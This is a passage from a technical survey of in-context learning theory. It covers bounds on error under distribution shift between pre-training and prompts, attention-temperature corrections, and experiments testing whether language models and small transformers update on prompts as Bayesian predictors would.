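$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(M(s)-f_\theta(x))^2\big]\le 4R\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\pi)+1\big)\,\varepsilon}\;+\;2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(m(s)-f_\theta(x))^2\big].$$

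The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The divergence appears only as a multiplier of the approximation error, so a perfect model would remove it. (In the density route for CLIP, by contrast, the chi-squared penalty on captions remained even with a perfect model.)

The second term is the error of the exact conditional mean on the user's tasks. Ma, Wang and Samworth prove that it falls as $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for every function the prior covers, where $n$ is the number of examples, $\beta$ the smoothness of the function and $d$ the number of inputs. The prior can mix functions of several smoothness levels, and the conditional mean attains the rate for each level without taking $\beta$ as an input. Even a method designed using $\mu$ couldn't achieve a faster rate, provided that each function is at most a fixed factor more common under $\mu$ than among pre-training functions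 of the same smoothness.

For a fixed model, however, more examples reduce only the second term. For a given prompt length and size of shift, the theorem requires a large enough transformer and enough pre-training tasks to make the first term negligible. For functions of one input with $\beta=2$, $\varepsilon$ has to fall by a factor of 3 each time the number of examples doubles if the first term is to shrink as fast as the second. If all the user's tasks belong to a group that made up 1% of pre-training, $\chi^2+1$ is 100, and $\varepsilon$ has to be 100 times smaller than it would without the shift.

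The divergence also grows quickly with dimension. If a task has 20 normally distributed coefficients, and each mean differs by one standard deviation between pre-training and the user's tasks, $\chi^2+1$ is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, even though no single coefficient looks unusual.

In the paper's simulations, each prompt had 30 examples of a function that varied along one direction in five dimensions. The error was nearly the same with and without the shift. It depended on smoothness about as the theory predicts, with its logarithm roughly linear in $2\beta/(2\beta+1)$. The plot covers four smoothness levels at one prompt length, so it is only indirect evidence for the rate in $n$. The authors expect that fine-tuning may still help when the shift is large, the model or its training set is too small, or the user's tasks lie outside the prior.

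### Heavy-tailed pre-training

A user with a single fixed task has an infinite chi-squared divergence from a continuous prior. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, avoid this problem by using the density of the prior at the user's task, $\pi(\theta^*)$. They assume an exact Bayesian predictor but allow almost any kind of task, including sequences whose terms depend on one another. After $n$ observations, the expected divergence between the user's task and the tasks that the posterior still considers is at most

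$$\frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,n}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}+O\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big).$$

The divergence, measured per observation, is the Rényi divergence of order $\rho$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. It is related to KL divergence. The shift adds a logarithmic term divided by $n$, so its effect on the error bound shrinks as $n$ grows. If the prior density at the task is zero, the bound no longer goes to zero.

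In the earlier Gaussian example of fading prior bias, the effect disappears even faster. The logarithm grows as $\theta^2/2$, so the shift term is of order $\theta^2/n$, but the squared bias is $\theta^2/(n+1)^2$.

The bound gives developers a reason to include more extreme tasks in pre-training. Compare a normal prior with a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that both have a variance of 1. The second has heavy tails, meaning that its density falls slowly far from the center:

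| Distance of the user's task from the prior mean | $\log(1/\pi)$, normal prior | $\log(1/\pi)$, Student-t prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

The normal prior needs about five times as many examples to reduce the leading term to the same level when the task is ten standard deviations out, but it has a small advantage when the task is one standard deviation out.

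The cost of heavy tails shows up when the number of pre-training tasks is finite. A few extreme tasks can then dominate the training loss, which makes it a less reliable guide to the loss on new tasks. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between the two losses, and for high levels of confidence the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{\delta^{-1/q}}{\sqrt N},$$

where $N$ is the number of pre-training tasks, $1-\delta$ the confidence level and $q$ the highest moment of the prior that is finite. At 99% confidence, the numerator is 10 for a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom ($q=2$) and about 1.7 with ten ($q=9$). To make up the difference, the heavier-tailed prior would need about 36 times as many tasks, leaving aside constants that also depend on $q$.

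To test both predictions, they trained transformers on tasks drawn from priors centered at zero with equal variance, then tested them on normally distributed tasks centered at increasing distances from zero. In linear regression with up to 64 examples and a fresh task at every training step, the normal prior did best under small shifts and the heavier-tailed priors did best under large ones. With few pre-training tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage even under large shifts. The first result also held for predicting the next value of a noisy process that keeps returning to its mean.

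A third experiment used long-memory processes, which should need more pre-training tasks because their observations depend more on one another. When the number of tasks fell from 5,000 to 500, the error without any distribution shift tripled for the process with the strongest dependence and barely changed for the one with the weakest.

These results support the trade-off for numerical tasks, although the experiments measured prediction error, not the posterior. Azizian and Hasan suggest that a long-tailed mixture of topics and tasks might have similar effects in language models, but they haven't tested this on text.

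### Distance between tasks

Prior densities and chi-squared divergences give no finite measure of the mismatch for tasks outside the prior, but the Wasserstein distance does. It is the smallest average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so it stays finite even if the two distributions share no outcomes.

Wakayama and Suzuki show that a shift in the inputs can change the Bayes gap by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of training prompts and the user's prompts. The constant depends on how smooth the model and the Bayesian predictor are. The posterior variance can also change, but this comes from the new inputs and would affect any predictor.

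*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* applies the idea to tasks. Each task is a distribution over labeled examples, so there is a Wasserstein distance between any two tasks. Using that as the cost of moving probability from one task to another gives a "lifted" distance $\mathbb{W}(\pi,\mu)$ between distributions over tasks. With $T$ pre-training tasks, $N$ examples of each and $n$ examples in the prompt, the excess loss is at most, up to constants,

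$$T^{-1/s}+N^{-1/D}+n^{-1/D}+N^{-1}+2C\,\mathbb{W}(\pi,\mu).$$

Here $D$ is the total number of coordinates in an input and its label, $s$ measures the complexity of the task distribution, and $C$ depends on the smoothness of the loss and the predictor. The last term is linear in the shift and does not shrink with more data of any kind.

An example shows why the bound can include a term that doesn't shrink as the user adds examples, even though such a term seems to contradict the other theorems. Let every input be 1, and let the user's labels be 3 plus noise. One model is pre-trained only on tasks with $\theta=0$, and another on tasks drawn from a standard normal prior. The lifted distance to the user's task is 3.00 in both cases. The first model can ignore the prompt and always return 0, which is perfect in pre-training but leaves a squared error of 9 however many examples the user adds.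 The second model's prediction approaches 3 if it returns the conditional mean. (The theorem requires bounded labels, so a strict version would cut off the tails.) The lifted distance doesn't measure whether the prior covers the task, so a bound that uses only this distance has to allow for the worse case.

The other parts of the bound are also loose. With 20 inputs and one label, $D$ is 21, so halving the term $n^{-1/D}$ takes about two million times as many examples, although the rate improves if the data lie near a surface of lower dimension. The constant $C$ contains a product over layers. If each layer can at most double a difference between two prompts, 24 layers can multiply the difference by about 17 million.

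The paper's experiments don't include a shift to new kinds of task. In the closest test, models trained on noiseless labels received noisy ones. Their errors stayed close to those of least squares, except when the number of examples was near the number of input dimensions, where least squares became unstable.

### Counting evidence with KL divergence

In the bound of Wies and colleagues, KL divergence leads to a condition on the number of examples. It measures how easily tasks can be distinguished using the prompt, not how far the prompt is from pre-training.

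Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning*, include both. They consider $H$ pre-training datasets, each with $n_1$ sequences from one concept $\theta_h$, and a prediction that conditions on all of this data as well as on the prompt. For each rival concept $\theta$, they define

$$c_1=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\theta_h\|\theta^*)-\mathrm{KL}(\theta_h\|\theta)\big],\qquad c_2=-\mathrm{KL}(\theta^*\|\theta).$$

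A negative $c_1$ means that the pre-training concepts are closer on average to the user's concept than to the rival. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are negative for every rival, and there is enough data to average out chance, the model's top answer is correct once

$$n_1H\,|c_1|+n\,|c_2|>\log\frac1\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ reflects the margin between the best answer and the others. (The exact condition makes $|c_1|$ and $|c_2|$ slightly smaller to allow for chance.) The prompt also needs more than $9\sigma^2/c_2^2$ examples, where $\sigma^2$ limits how much the evidence varies between sequences. With $\sigma=1$, that means 36 examples if the divergence is 0.5 and 144 if it is 0.25.

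The requirement on $c_1$ excludes mismatches in which pre-training favors the wrong concept. If the same arithmetic applied there, and each of a million training sequences favored the wrong concept by 0.01, it would take 10,000 examples to outweigh them, even if each example favored the right concept by 1. Real prompts need far fewer. The figure is so high because Song and colleagues treat every pre-training sequence as evidence about the concept behind the prompt. In the mixture model of Xie and colleagues, the training documents determine only the prior odds, so overcoming odds of 99 to 1 takes 4.6 units of evidence, however many documents there were.

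Song and colleagues tested the role of similarity by fine-tuning GPT-2 on classification datasets and prompting it to detect hate speech in tweets. Accuracy was 62% after training on one similar dataset and 59% after one dissimilar dataset. But two dissimilar datasets also gave 62%, and adding a similar one to them lowered accuracy to 60%. Similarity had a clearer effect when a larger version of GPT-2 was tested on film reviews, where accuracy was 95.7% after two similar datasets and 84.7% after two dissimilar ones.

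### Which shifts an attention layer can absorb

These theorems summarize the mismatch in one number, but the effect of the mismatch also depends on what has shifted. Demir and Doğan (2025) analyze this dependence in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, for linear regression with a single attention layer. They compare linear attention with a close approximation of softmax attention, the standard kind, in which the attention weights on the examples add up to 1. They set the layer's parameters to imitate the best ridge regression for the training distribution.

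| What shifts | Effect | With more examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the inputs | Harms linear attention but not the softmax version, which subtracts the mean | Harm to linear attention remains |
| Covariance of the inputs | Harms both | Remains |
| Distribution of tasks | Harms predictions from short prompts | Fades |
| Amount of noise | Harms predictions from short prompts | Fades |

A change in the task distribution or noise level affects how strongly the layer should pull its estimate toward the prior, which matters less as the prompt includes more examples. More examples don't remove the error from a change in the input covariance, because the layer's weights are fixed and contain the inverse of the pre-training covariance, as in the toy model of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett.

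Demir and Doğan reduce the damage by changing the attention temperature $\tau$, which divides the attention scores before softmax turns them into weights. (The more familiar sampling temperature acts on the model's output probabilities.) Suppose the inputs and coefficients had variance 1 in pre-training and have variances $a$ and $b$ in the prompt, where the noise variance is $\sigma^2$. For inputs with $d$ coordinates and a prompt of $l$ items, including the query, the best temperature is approximately

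$$\tau\approx a+\frac1l\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{b}+ad\Big).$$

For long prompts, this equals $a$. In the toy model, tripling the inputs made the predictions nine times too large. Here $a=9$, and dividing the predictions by 9 corrects them exactly.

One number, $\tau$, can't correct a covariance that changes by different amounts in different directions. Suppose there are two inputs, and the first becomes three times as large while the second stays the same. Minimizing the error for a long prompt gives $\tau\approx8.9$. This reduces the mean squared error, excluding noise, from 576 to about 0.79, but it makes the second input's contribution 89% too small, and more examples don't correct that.

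The formula also changes the temperature when nothing has shifted. With $a=b=1$, low noise and as many items as coordinates, it gives a temperature of about 2. The paper notes that its pre-trained weights aren't always optimal, so some of the benefit for short prompts probably comes from correcting those weights. In the paper's simulations, the best temperature brought the layer back close to the Bayesian optimum under a shift in input covariance and under heavier noise.

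They also tried changing the temperature in Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model, using science questions and prompt examples, some of which had plausible but wrong answers. Adjusting the temperature in every layer raised accuracy, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers, which is consistent with the formula. The formula doesn't cover this model, so they estimated the best temperature from the variance of the attention scores divided by their mean.

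### The choice of examples and templates

Two prompts for the same task can differ in how well their examples identify it. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, by the same authors as *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, try to include this in a bound. They draw a straight line from a pre-training prompt to the user's prompt and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the loss changes along it, counting the line's length as 1. Ambiguous examples make $L$ large, because small changes to the prompt can switch the model from one task to another. The bound, stated informally, is

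$$\text{loss on the user's prompt}\le O\big(\kappa^{L^2}\big)\times\text{largest loss on pre-training prompts},$$

where $\kappa$ measures the distribution shift. In the proof, $\kappa$ is at least 4, so $L=3$ already gives a factor of 262,144.

The inequality can't hold exactly as stated. The loss could be zero on every pre-training prompt and rise steadily to a positive value at the user's prompt, but the formula would still give zero there. The proof sketch includes an error term that the informal statement omits. The definition of $L$ gives a simpler bound: the loss at the end of the line is at most the loss at the start plus $L$. Better pre-training reduces only the loss at the start.

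Their addition experiment fits the simpler bound at least as well. They compared three versions of a small Llama model with different amounts of training on six-digit addition. The best-trained version was the most accurate on six digits, but the gaps narrowed as the numbers grew to ten digits, where all three had similarly low accuracy. If the shift multiplied the training error, the gaps should have widened at first.

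The choice of examples affects accuracy. When asked to name a person associated with a company, Qwen3-235B was 85% accurate with eight examples that identified the rule and 65% accurate with eight ambiguous ones.

For templates, the result again depends on whether the wording varies. The effect of a wrong instruction fades with more examples if they all repeat it, but the bound keeps a constant term if each example has a different wrong instruction. That term doesn't prove that the effect lasts, but Tong and colleagues found a lasting effect in Qwen3-235B. As they added examples with varying wrong operators to an addition prompt, the output became more sensitive to the operators.

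### What more examples remove

| Source of the bound | Measure of the shift | Vanishes with more examples | Remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of measure | Largest ratio of prompt probabilities | Nothing | Approximation error times $B$ |
| *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* | Chi-squared divergence between task distributions | Error of the exact conditional mean | Approximation error, enlarged by the shift |
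| Azizian and Hasan | Prior density at the user's task | The shift term | An error if the density is zero |
| *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* | Lifted Wasserstein distance | Error from the finite prompt | The shift term |
| Song and colleagues | Average KL divergence from pre-training concepts | Weight on rival concepts | Nothing, if the user's concept is the closest to pre-training |
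| Demir and Doğan | Changes in means, variances and noise | Effects of task and noise shift | Effect of a new input covariance |
| Tong and colleagues | Steepness of the loss between prompts | Effect of one repeated instruction | Possible effect of varying wrong instructions |

Nobody can compute any of these bounds for a deployed language model, because they depend on an unobserved distribution of pre-training tasks. A user with access to the weights can measure the attention scores and set the temperature from them. Anyone can reword a prompt to see how much the answer changes, but this gives only a lower estimate of $L$.

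The prospects are better for models trained on simulated data, such as those that make predictions from tables, because their developers choose the prior. The developers can calculate its density at any task they can specify and give it heavier tails before training starts.

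## Do trained models follow Bayes' rule on prompts?

Many of the bounds above take an exact Bayesian predictor as the ideal and treat a trained model as an approximation to it. How close trained models come is an empirical question, and people who argue about it often have different claims in mind. One is the mathematical result from earlier that the ideal predictor for tasks drawn from a prior is Bayesian. No experiment could refute this, because it isn't about any particular network. A bolder claim is that small transformers come close to the ideal after training on task mixtures that researchers designed. The boldest is that large language models also come close on ordinary prompts, where nobody knows the prior.

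Skeptics dispute both of the bolder claims. Their most direct argument uses a property of Bayesian prediction that anyone can check without knowing the prior.

### What Bayesian prediction requires

Suppose the order of some observations carries no information, as with repeated flips of one coin. A predictor treats them as exchangeable if every ordering $\sigma$ has the same probability:

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n)}).$$

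De Finetti's theorem connects exchangeability to Bayes' rule. A predictor that treats an infinite series of observations as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who assumes the observations are drawn independently from an unknown distribution and has a prior over that distribution. Conversely, any such Bayesian treats the series as exchangeable.

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which is easier to test:

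$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)\quad\text{for every }k\ge1.$$

The left side is the prediction for the next observation. We can estimate the right side by having the model generate $k-1$ observations, recording its prediction for observation $n+k$, and averaging over many runs. The two sides agree for an exchangeable predictor because swapping observations $n+1$ and $n+k$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

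Take the Bayesian coin predictor with a uniform prior. After two heads and a tail, it gives heads a probability of 3/5. If it now generates a flip, the prediction rises to 4/6 after a head and falls to 3/6 after a tail. The average is

$$\tfrac35\times\tfrac46+\tfrac25\times\tfrac36=\tfrac35,$$

as before.

But the martingale property doesn't imply exchangeability. For example, suppose a predictor starts with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, and halves all its counts before adding each new flip. It gives heads a probability of 0.375 after a head and then a tail, but 0.625 after a tail and then a head. The order of the flips changes its prediction, yet sampling more flips from the predictor leaves its probability of heads the same on average.

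### The clinical trial

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a drug trial to explain why this matters in practice. A company compares a new headache drug with ibuprofen in 100 patients, 50 on each, and records who is free of symptoms after four hours. Halfway through, it wants to know whether to continue, so it gives the first 50 results to a language model and has the model generate data for the remaining 50 patients. It repeats this many times to estimate the average result of the completed trial.

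Suppose the model gives the next patient on the new drug a 60% chance of relief, but gives the same patient 70% on average if it generates 40 others first. The generated patients add no information to the first 50 records, so nothing in the data justifies the increase. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination. The forecast also depends on the order in which the company fills in the gaps, even though the order of the patients is meaningless by design.

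The company might also want to know how much it would learn from 50 more real patients. With a Bayesian predictor, the success rate varies from one long generated continuation to another, and this variation measures the uncertainty that more data would remove (epistemic uncertainty). The remaining uncertainty comes from variation between patients, which remains even when the success rate is known (aleatoric uncertainty). If the martingale property fails, the split between the two no longer has a clear meaning.

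### What the martingale test found

Falck and colleagues ran the test on three kinds of synthetic data. They tested Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters and public weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. One statistic measured whether the average drifted along a generated path. Another measured whether each observation was related as strongly to later observations as to the next one. They compared both statistics with the range that a Bayesian reference model would produce.

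| Data | Observations in the prompt | Observations generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of three coins |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Clear violations for every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | Violations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

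The violations on long paths are the weakest part of this evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100, so even a good approximation to Bayes' rule would eventually drift. Falck and colleagues kept most of their tests short for this reason. The failures on normal data and patient records are harder to dismiss.

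They also checked whether uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate with more data. In a Bayesian coin model, the spread of the estimated bias falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The spread fell more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results describe that generation. GPT-3 did better on the coin task than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. This ranking doesn't suggest that better models are automatically more Bayesian. Falck and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Work on belief updating has continued with newer designs, such as *BayesBench* (2026), which presents the flips over several turns of a conversation and, in one version, gives the model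 a running total before it predicts.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. But their tests only reject Bayesian inference that treats the observations as exchangeable, and a perfect model of text need not treat them that way. If people who make up coin flips avoid long runs, the exact conditional $p(\cdot\mid\text{prompt})$ will also produce fewer of them and fail the test. Exact inference under the latent-concept account would fail too, because its hidden Markov chains make the order of examples informative. This defense doesn't help the drug company, which knows that its patients are exchangeable. The model's forecast is wrong for that purpose whether the model fits $p$ badly or $p$ itself doesn't treat the patients as exchangeable.

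### Networks that ignore their own prior

Experiments on small transformers, where the prior is known exactly, raise a different challenge. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-style networks on linear regression with eight coefficients, up to 16 examples per prompt and noisy labels. They drew a fixed list of coefficient vectors from a normal distribution and used only those in training, with new inputs and noise for each prompt.

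Two predictors from earlier are natural references for trained models. The list predictor, the weighted average over the listed tasks, has the lowest possible training loss. Ridge regression is best for new tasks from the same normal distribution.

With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the list predictor, doing very well on listed tasks and badly on new ones. As the list grew, the network approached ridge regression much sooner than the exact list predictor did. More training data per task moved the network toward the list predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and toward ridge regression when it was above. Even at 32,768 tasks, each task appeared about 3,900 times in 128 million training sequences, so the network had many chances to learn the list. The threshold was higher for larger networks and lower with stronger weight decay,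 a penalty on large weights.

Raventós and colleagues call the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian because it doesn't follow from the prior that generated the training data. The network's predictions are still close to those of a Bayesian whose prior includes tasks that never occurred in training. It handles new tasks well because it has not fully minimized its training loss. This is a serious problem for the theory of prompting, because the Bayesian account predicts from the pre-training distribution which tasks a prompt can get a model to do, and that prediction fails here.

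### A prior that favors simplicity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that whether a network counts as Bayesian depends on the assumptions made about it. They trained transformers on regression, classification, and predicting the colors of balls drawn from an urn. In all three, the networks mostly behaved like either the list predictor, $p_{\text{list}}$, or the predictor for the wider distribution, $p_{\text{wide}}$. With a moderate number of tasks, a network often began close to $p_{\text{wide}}$ and moved toward $p_{\text{list}}$ later in training.

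They explain this by treating training itself as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. The network's output is then

$$w\,p_{\text{list}}+(1-w)\,p_{\text{wide}},\qquad \log\frac{w}{1-w}=c\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the list predictor's training loss is, and $\Delta K$ reflects how much more complex it is, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A long list compresses badly, so the network behaves like the simpler predictor at first and switches only after enough evidence for the list has built up. With three fitted constants, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions, including under conditions not used in the fit.

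It also predicts that the switch comes disproportionately later as the number of tasks grows, and the experiments supported this until late in training. It contradicts one of Raventós and colleagues' conclusions. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks move slowly toward the list predictor even with many tasks, so the threshold may partly reflect how long training ran.

The networks' behavior can look rational in this way without being Bayesian on the prompt. The weight $w$ depends on training and doesn't change with the prompt, whereas a Bayesian who was unsure between the two priors would update it after each example. Suppose $w$ is ½, the list contains only a fair coin, and the wider prior is uniform. After one head, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.583. If it first generates another flip and adds it to the prompt, its average prediction drops to 0.573, but the martingale property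 requires the average to stay at 0.583. The problem is small for most of the networks, which were close to one predictor or the other because the switch between them was fast.

### Biased starting points and short memories

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) defend language models in a related way, arguing that most of the deviation comes from bad priors rather than faulty updating. They tested small models with public weights, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Before any flips, every model favored heads. Telling models without instruction tuning how often the coin landed on heads had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Showing flips in the prompt worked better. Three flips helped a lot, but even 100 didn't make the predictions fully match the coin's bias.

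The detailed results support the argument less well than the paper's title suggests. In one experiment, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. Gupta and colleagues fitted the predictions with a Bayesian model that multiplies its old counts by a factor $\gamma$ at each flip. Ordinary updating for a coin with a fixed bias has $\gamma=1$, but the best-fitting $\gamma$ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.49 for Gemma-2-2B. Instruction tuning lowered $\gamma$ for Llama and Gemma and raised it for Mistral.

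With a factor of 0.88, a flip keeps about 8% of its original weight after 20 more flips. On a fixed coin with 20% heads, a counter that discounts this way would typically be off by about 10 percentage points however long the prompt is, while one that weighted 100 flips equally would be off by about 4. The discounting could be a flaw in the updating, or it could be correct Bayesian updating from a prior that allows the coin to change, as it did in this experiment. Telling these explanations apart would require fitting $\gamma$ separately on sequences from a coin that never changes.

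### Bayesian on average over orderings

If discounting makes the order of examples matter, one could average the predictions over many orders. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail exact exchangeability and ask how much this costs. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, which ignores order, $q_g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ its average over orders. Then

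$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge0.$$

The left side is the average extra log loss from using a single order, and $J$ is the part that averaging over orders removes. For example, if the right prediction is 0.5 and the model gives 0.6 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the average is right and $J$ is about 0.03 bits.

They measured these quantities in Qwen2.5, a family of models with public weights from Alibaba, after mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into each model's output. After 256 binary symbols, the extra loss from a single order was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. Averaging over orders left about 0.002 and 0.001 bits, in a slightly different measure, so most of the small remaining error came from order.

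The researchers traced much of the order effect to the signals that encode each token's position in a transformer. When they restarted the position count at each example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21, although the log loss rose slightly. A small transformer they trained without position signals showed no order effect.

Chlon and colleagues have a good case that one-step predictions on long lists of symbols are close to Bayesian. It is less clear that they are close enough for the clinical trial forecast. KL divergences add up along a generated sequence, so an error of 0.02 bits per patient becomes a full bit over 50 patients, which could change the forecast substantially. A user who sends one prompt also gets the prediction for a single ordering, not the average over orderings.

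Accuracy after 256 symbols can't show that a model is Bayesian, because by then the raw frequencies give almost the same prediction. Chlon and colleagues also looked at short prompts. With four binary symbols, the smaller model's order-averaged prediction was closer to the Bayesian one than to the raw frequencies by 0.134 bits, and with 256 the difference vanished. This rules out a predictor that gives unseen symbols zero probability, but not a simple smoothing rule such as adding one to each count, which is the Bayesian predictor for a uniform prior.

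Their regression test is more informative. Least squares and Bayesian regression can agree on the most likely value, but Bayesian regression gives a wider predictive distribution to account for uncertainty about the coefficients. With four examples, Qwen2.5's predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones in 95% of prompts. They still differed from the Bayesian predictions by about 0.75 bits, a far larger error than with binary symbols.

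Real tasks usually have no Bayesian reference to compare with, so an experiment can only measure how much a model's sensitivity to order increases its loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, averaging over 16 orders reduced the smaller Qwen model's log loss by only 0.002 and made no clear difference to its accuracy. When the model answered questions from a set of retrieved passages, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was about a tenth as large.

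### Reading the prior from generated data

Comparing predictions can fail to distinguish predictors with different priors. A predictor whose prior allows only a fair coin and one with a uniform prior over the coin's probability of heads both give the first flip a 50% chance of heads. Generating many sequences of 100 flips from each predictor would tell them apart. The first will produce around 50 heads nearly every time, but the second is equally likely to produce any number from 0 to 100.

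*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* turns this into a general method. It starts a transformer from an empty prompt, lets it generate a long sequence and computes the task that best fits the result. Repeating this gives samples from the prior implied by the network's predictions, and starting from a real prompt gives samples from the implied posterior. For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, both sets of samples closely matched the exact prior and posterior.

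When networks were trained on only a few tasks, the method also recovered the list of those tasks. As the number of tasks increased, the implied posterior moved from the list toward the wider distribution, much as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. With urns, this shift was visible in the posterior but not in the predictions at the prompt length tested, so recovering the posterior can be worth the extra work.

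In regression with eight training tasks, however, prompts from unfamiliar tasks led to a posterior that matched neither reference. Either the network isn't Bayesian on these prompts or the method fails, and the paper doesn't establish which. The method needs the generated data to become exchangeable in the long run, which a trained network doesn't guarantee. It is unknown whether the method would work on large language models, and the violations Falck and colleagues found are a reason for caution.

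### Forecasting a network's mistakes

A network trained to predict well will resemble the best predictor on familiar data almost by definition. Much stronger evidence that it follows Bayes' rule would be if it also made the mistakes that a Bayesian with the same prior would make. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tested this by using the training distribution to calculate how a Bayesian predictor would behave, then measuring transformers under new conditions.

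In one set-up, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of symbols, and each symbol in the pair follows its own random process. A Bayesian who assumes this structure learns quickly, because two small tables of transition probabilities take far less data to estimate than one large one. Scrambling the token labels makes the assumption wrong, but the Bayesian can't abandon it however much data arrives. In some other tests, the processes change midway. Others measure how much a network gains from the order of earlier tokens when every context has the same underlying token frequencies.

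| Quantity, in bits | Bayesian value | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Total saved over 256 flips by knowing that the coin has one of two biases | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Extra loss per token with scrambled labels, after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Extra loss per token when both processes have changed, after 1,024 tokens | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Gain per token from the order of earlier tokens, after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

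The scrambled labels provide the strongest evidence, because the prior only does harm there. A network that learned each prompt's statistics from scratch would eventually have done better. The result for changing processes is weaker evidence. The figure of 0.345 is twice the extra loss when one process changes, but any predictor that handles the two halves separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

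Good agreement also required enough capacity. When the table linking tokens to pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer networks did no better than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training came within about 0.002 bits of one that assumed pairs existed.

These networks stayed close to the training prior, while those of Raventós and colleagues departed from it, probably because Feder and Urbanke drew new parameters for every training sequence, which left no finite list of parameters for a network to learn or ignore. A language model's training text probably combines the two setups, since some facts and formats recur many times and others occur once. Feder and Urbanke's largest network had 26 million parameters. They caution that a network can match the loss of a Bayesian predictor without computing a posterior.

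### Which test separates the positions

Each test catches some departures from Bayes' rule and misses others, as four simple coin predictors show:

| Predictor | Effect of reordering the flips | Average prediction after generating more flips | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a uniform prior | None | Unchanged | None |
| Raw frequency of heads | None | Unchanged | A very short prompt (after one head, it rules out tails) |
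| Bayesian counts that fade with age | Changes the prediction | Unchanged | Reordering |
| Fixed mix of a fair coin and a uniform prior | None | Drifts | Generated continuations |

For language models on exchangeable data, the most useful combination of tests is therefore short prompts, reordered prompts and generated continuations. A model that passed all three would be hard to distinguish from a Bayesian. Even a model that failed could still be Bayesian under an unusual prior, such as one in which the coin can change between flips, and no single result can rule that out.

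Fixing the prior in advance would make the claim that trained models follow Bayes' rule on prompts testable. Researchers could estimate a language model's implied prior from its predictions on one set of short prompts, allowing for coins that change, and then use that prior to forecast, in bits, the model's behavior on reordered prompts, much longer prompts and its own continuations. The Bayesian account explains something about the model if one prior forecasts all of these, but it adds nothing to a list of the model's predictions if each test needs a different prior.

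## Can the bias be reduced without the pre-training data?

Users seldom have access to a model's training data and can't change what the model has learned, but they can change their prompts and the rule that turns the model's scores into an answer. Either change can raise accuracy considerably. But every correction needs a substitute for the missing data, and most also assume that the classes are equally common.

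### Better captions for CLIP

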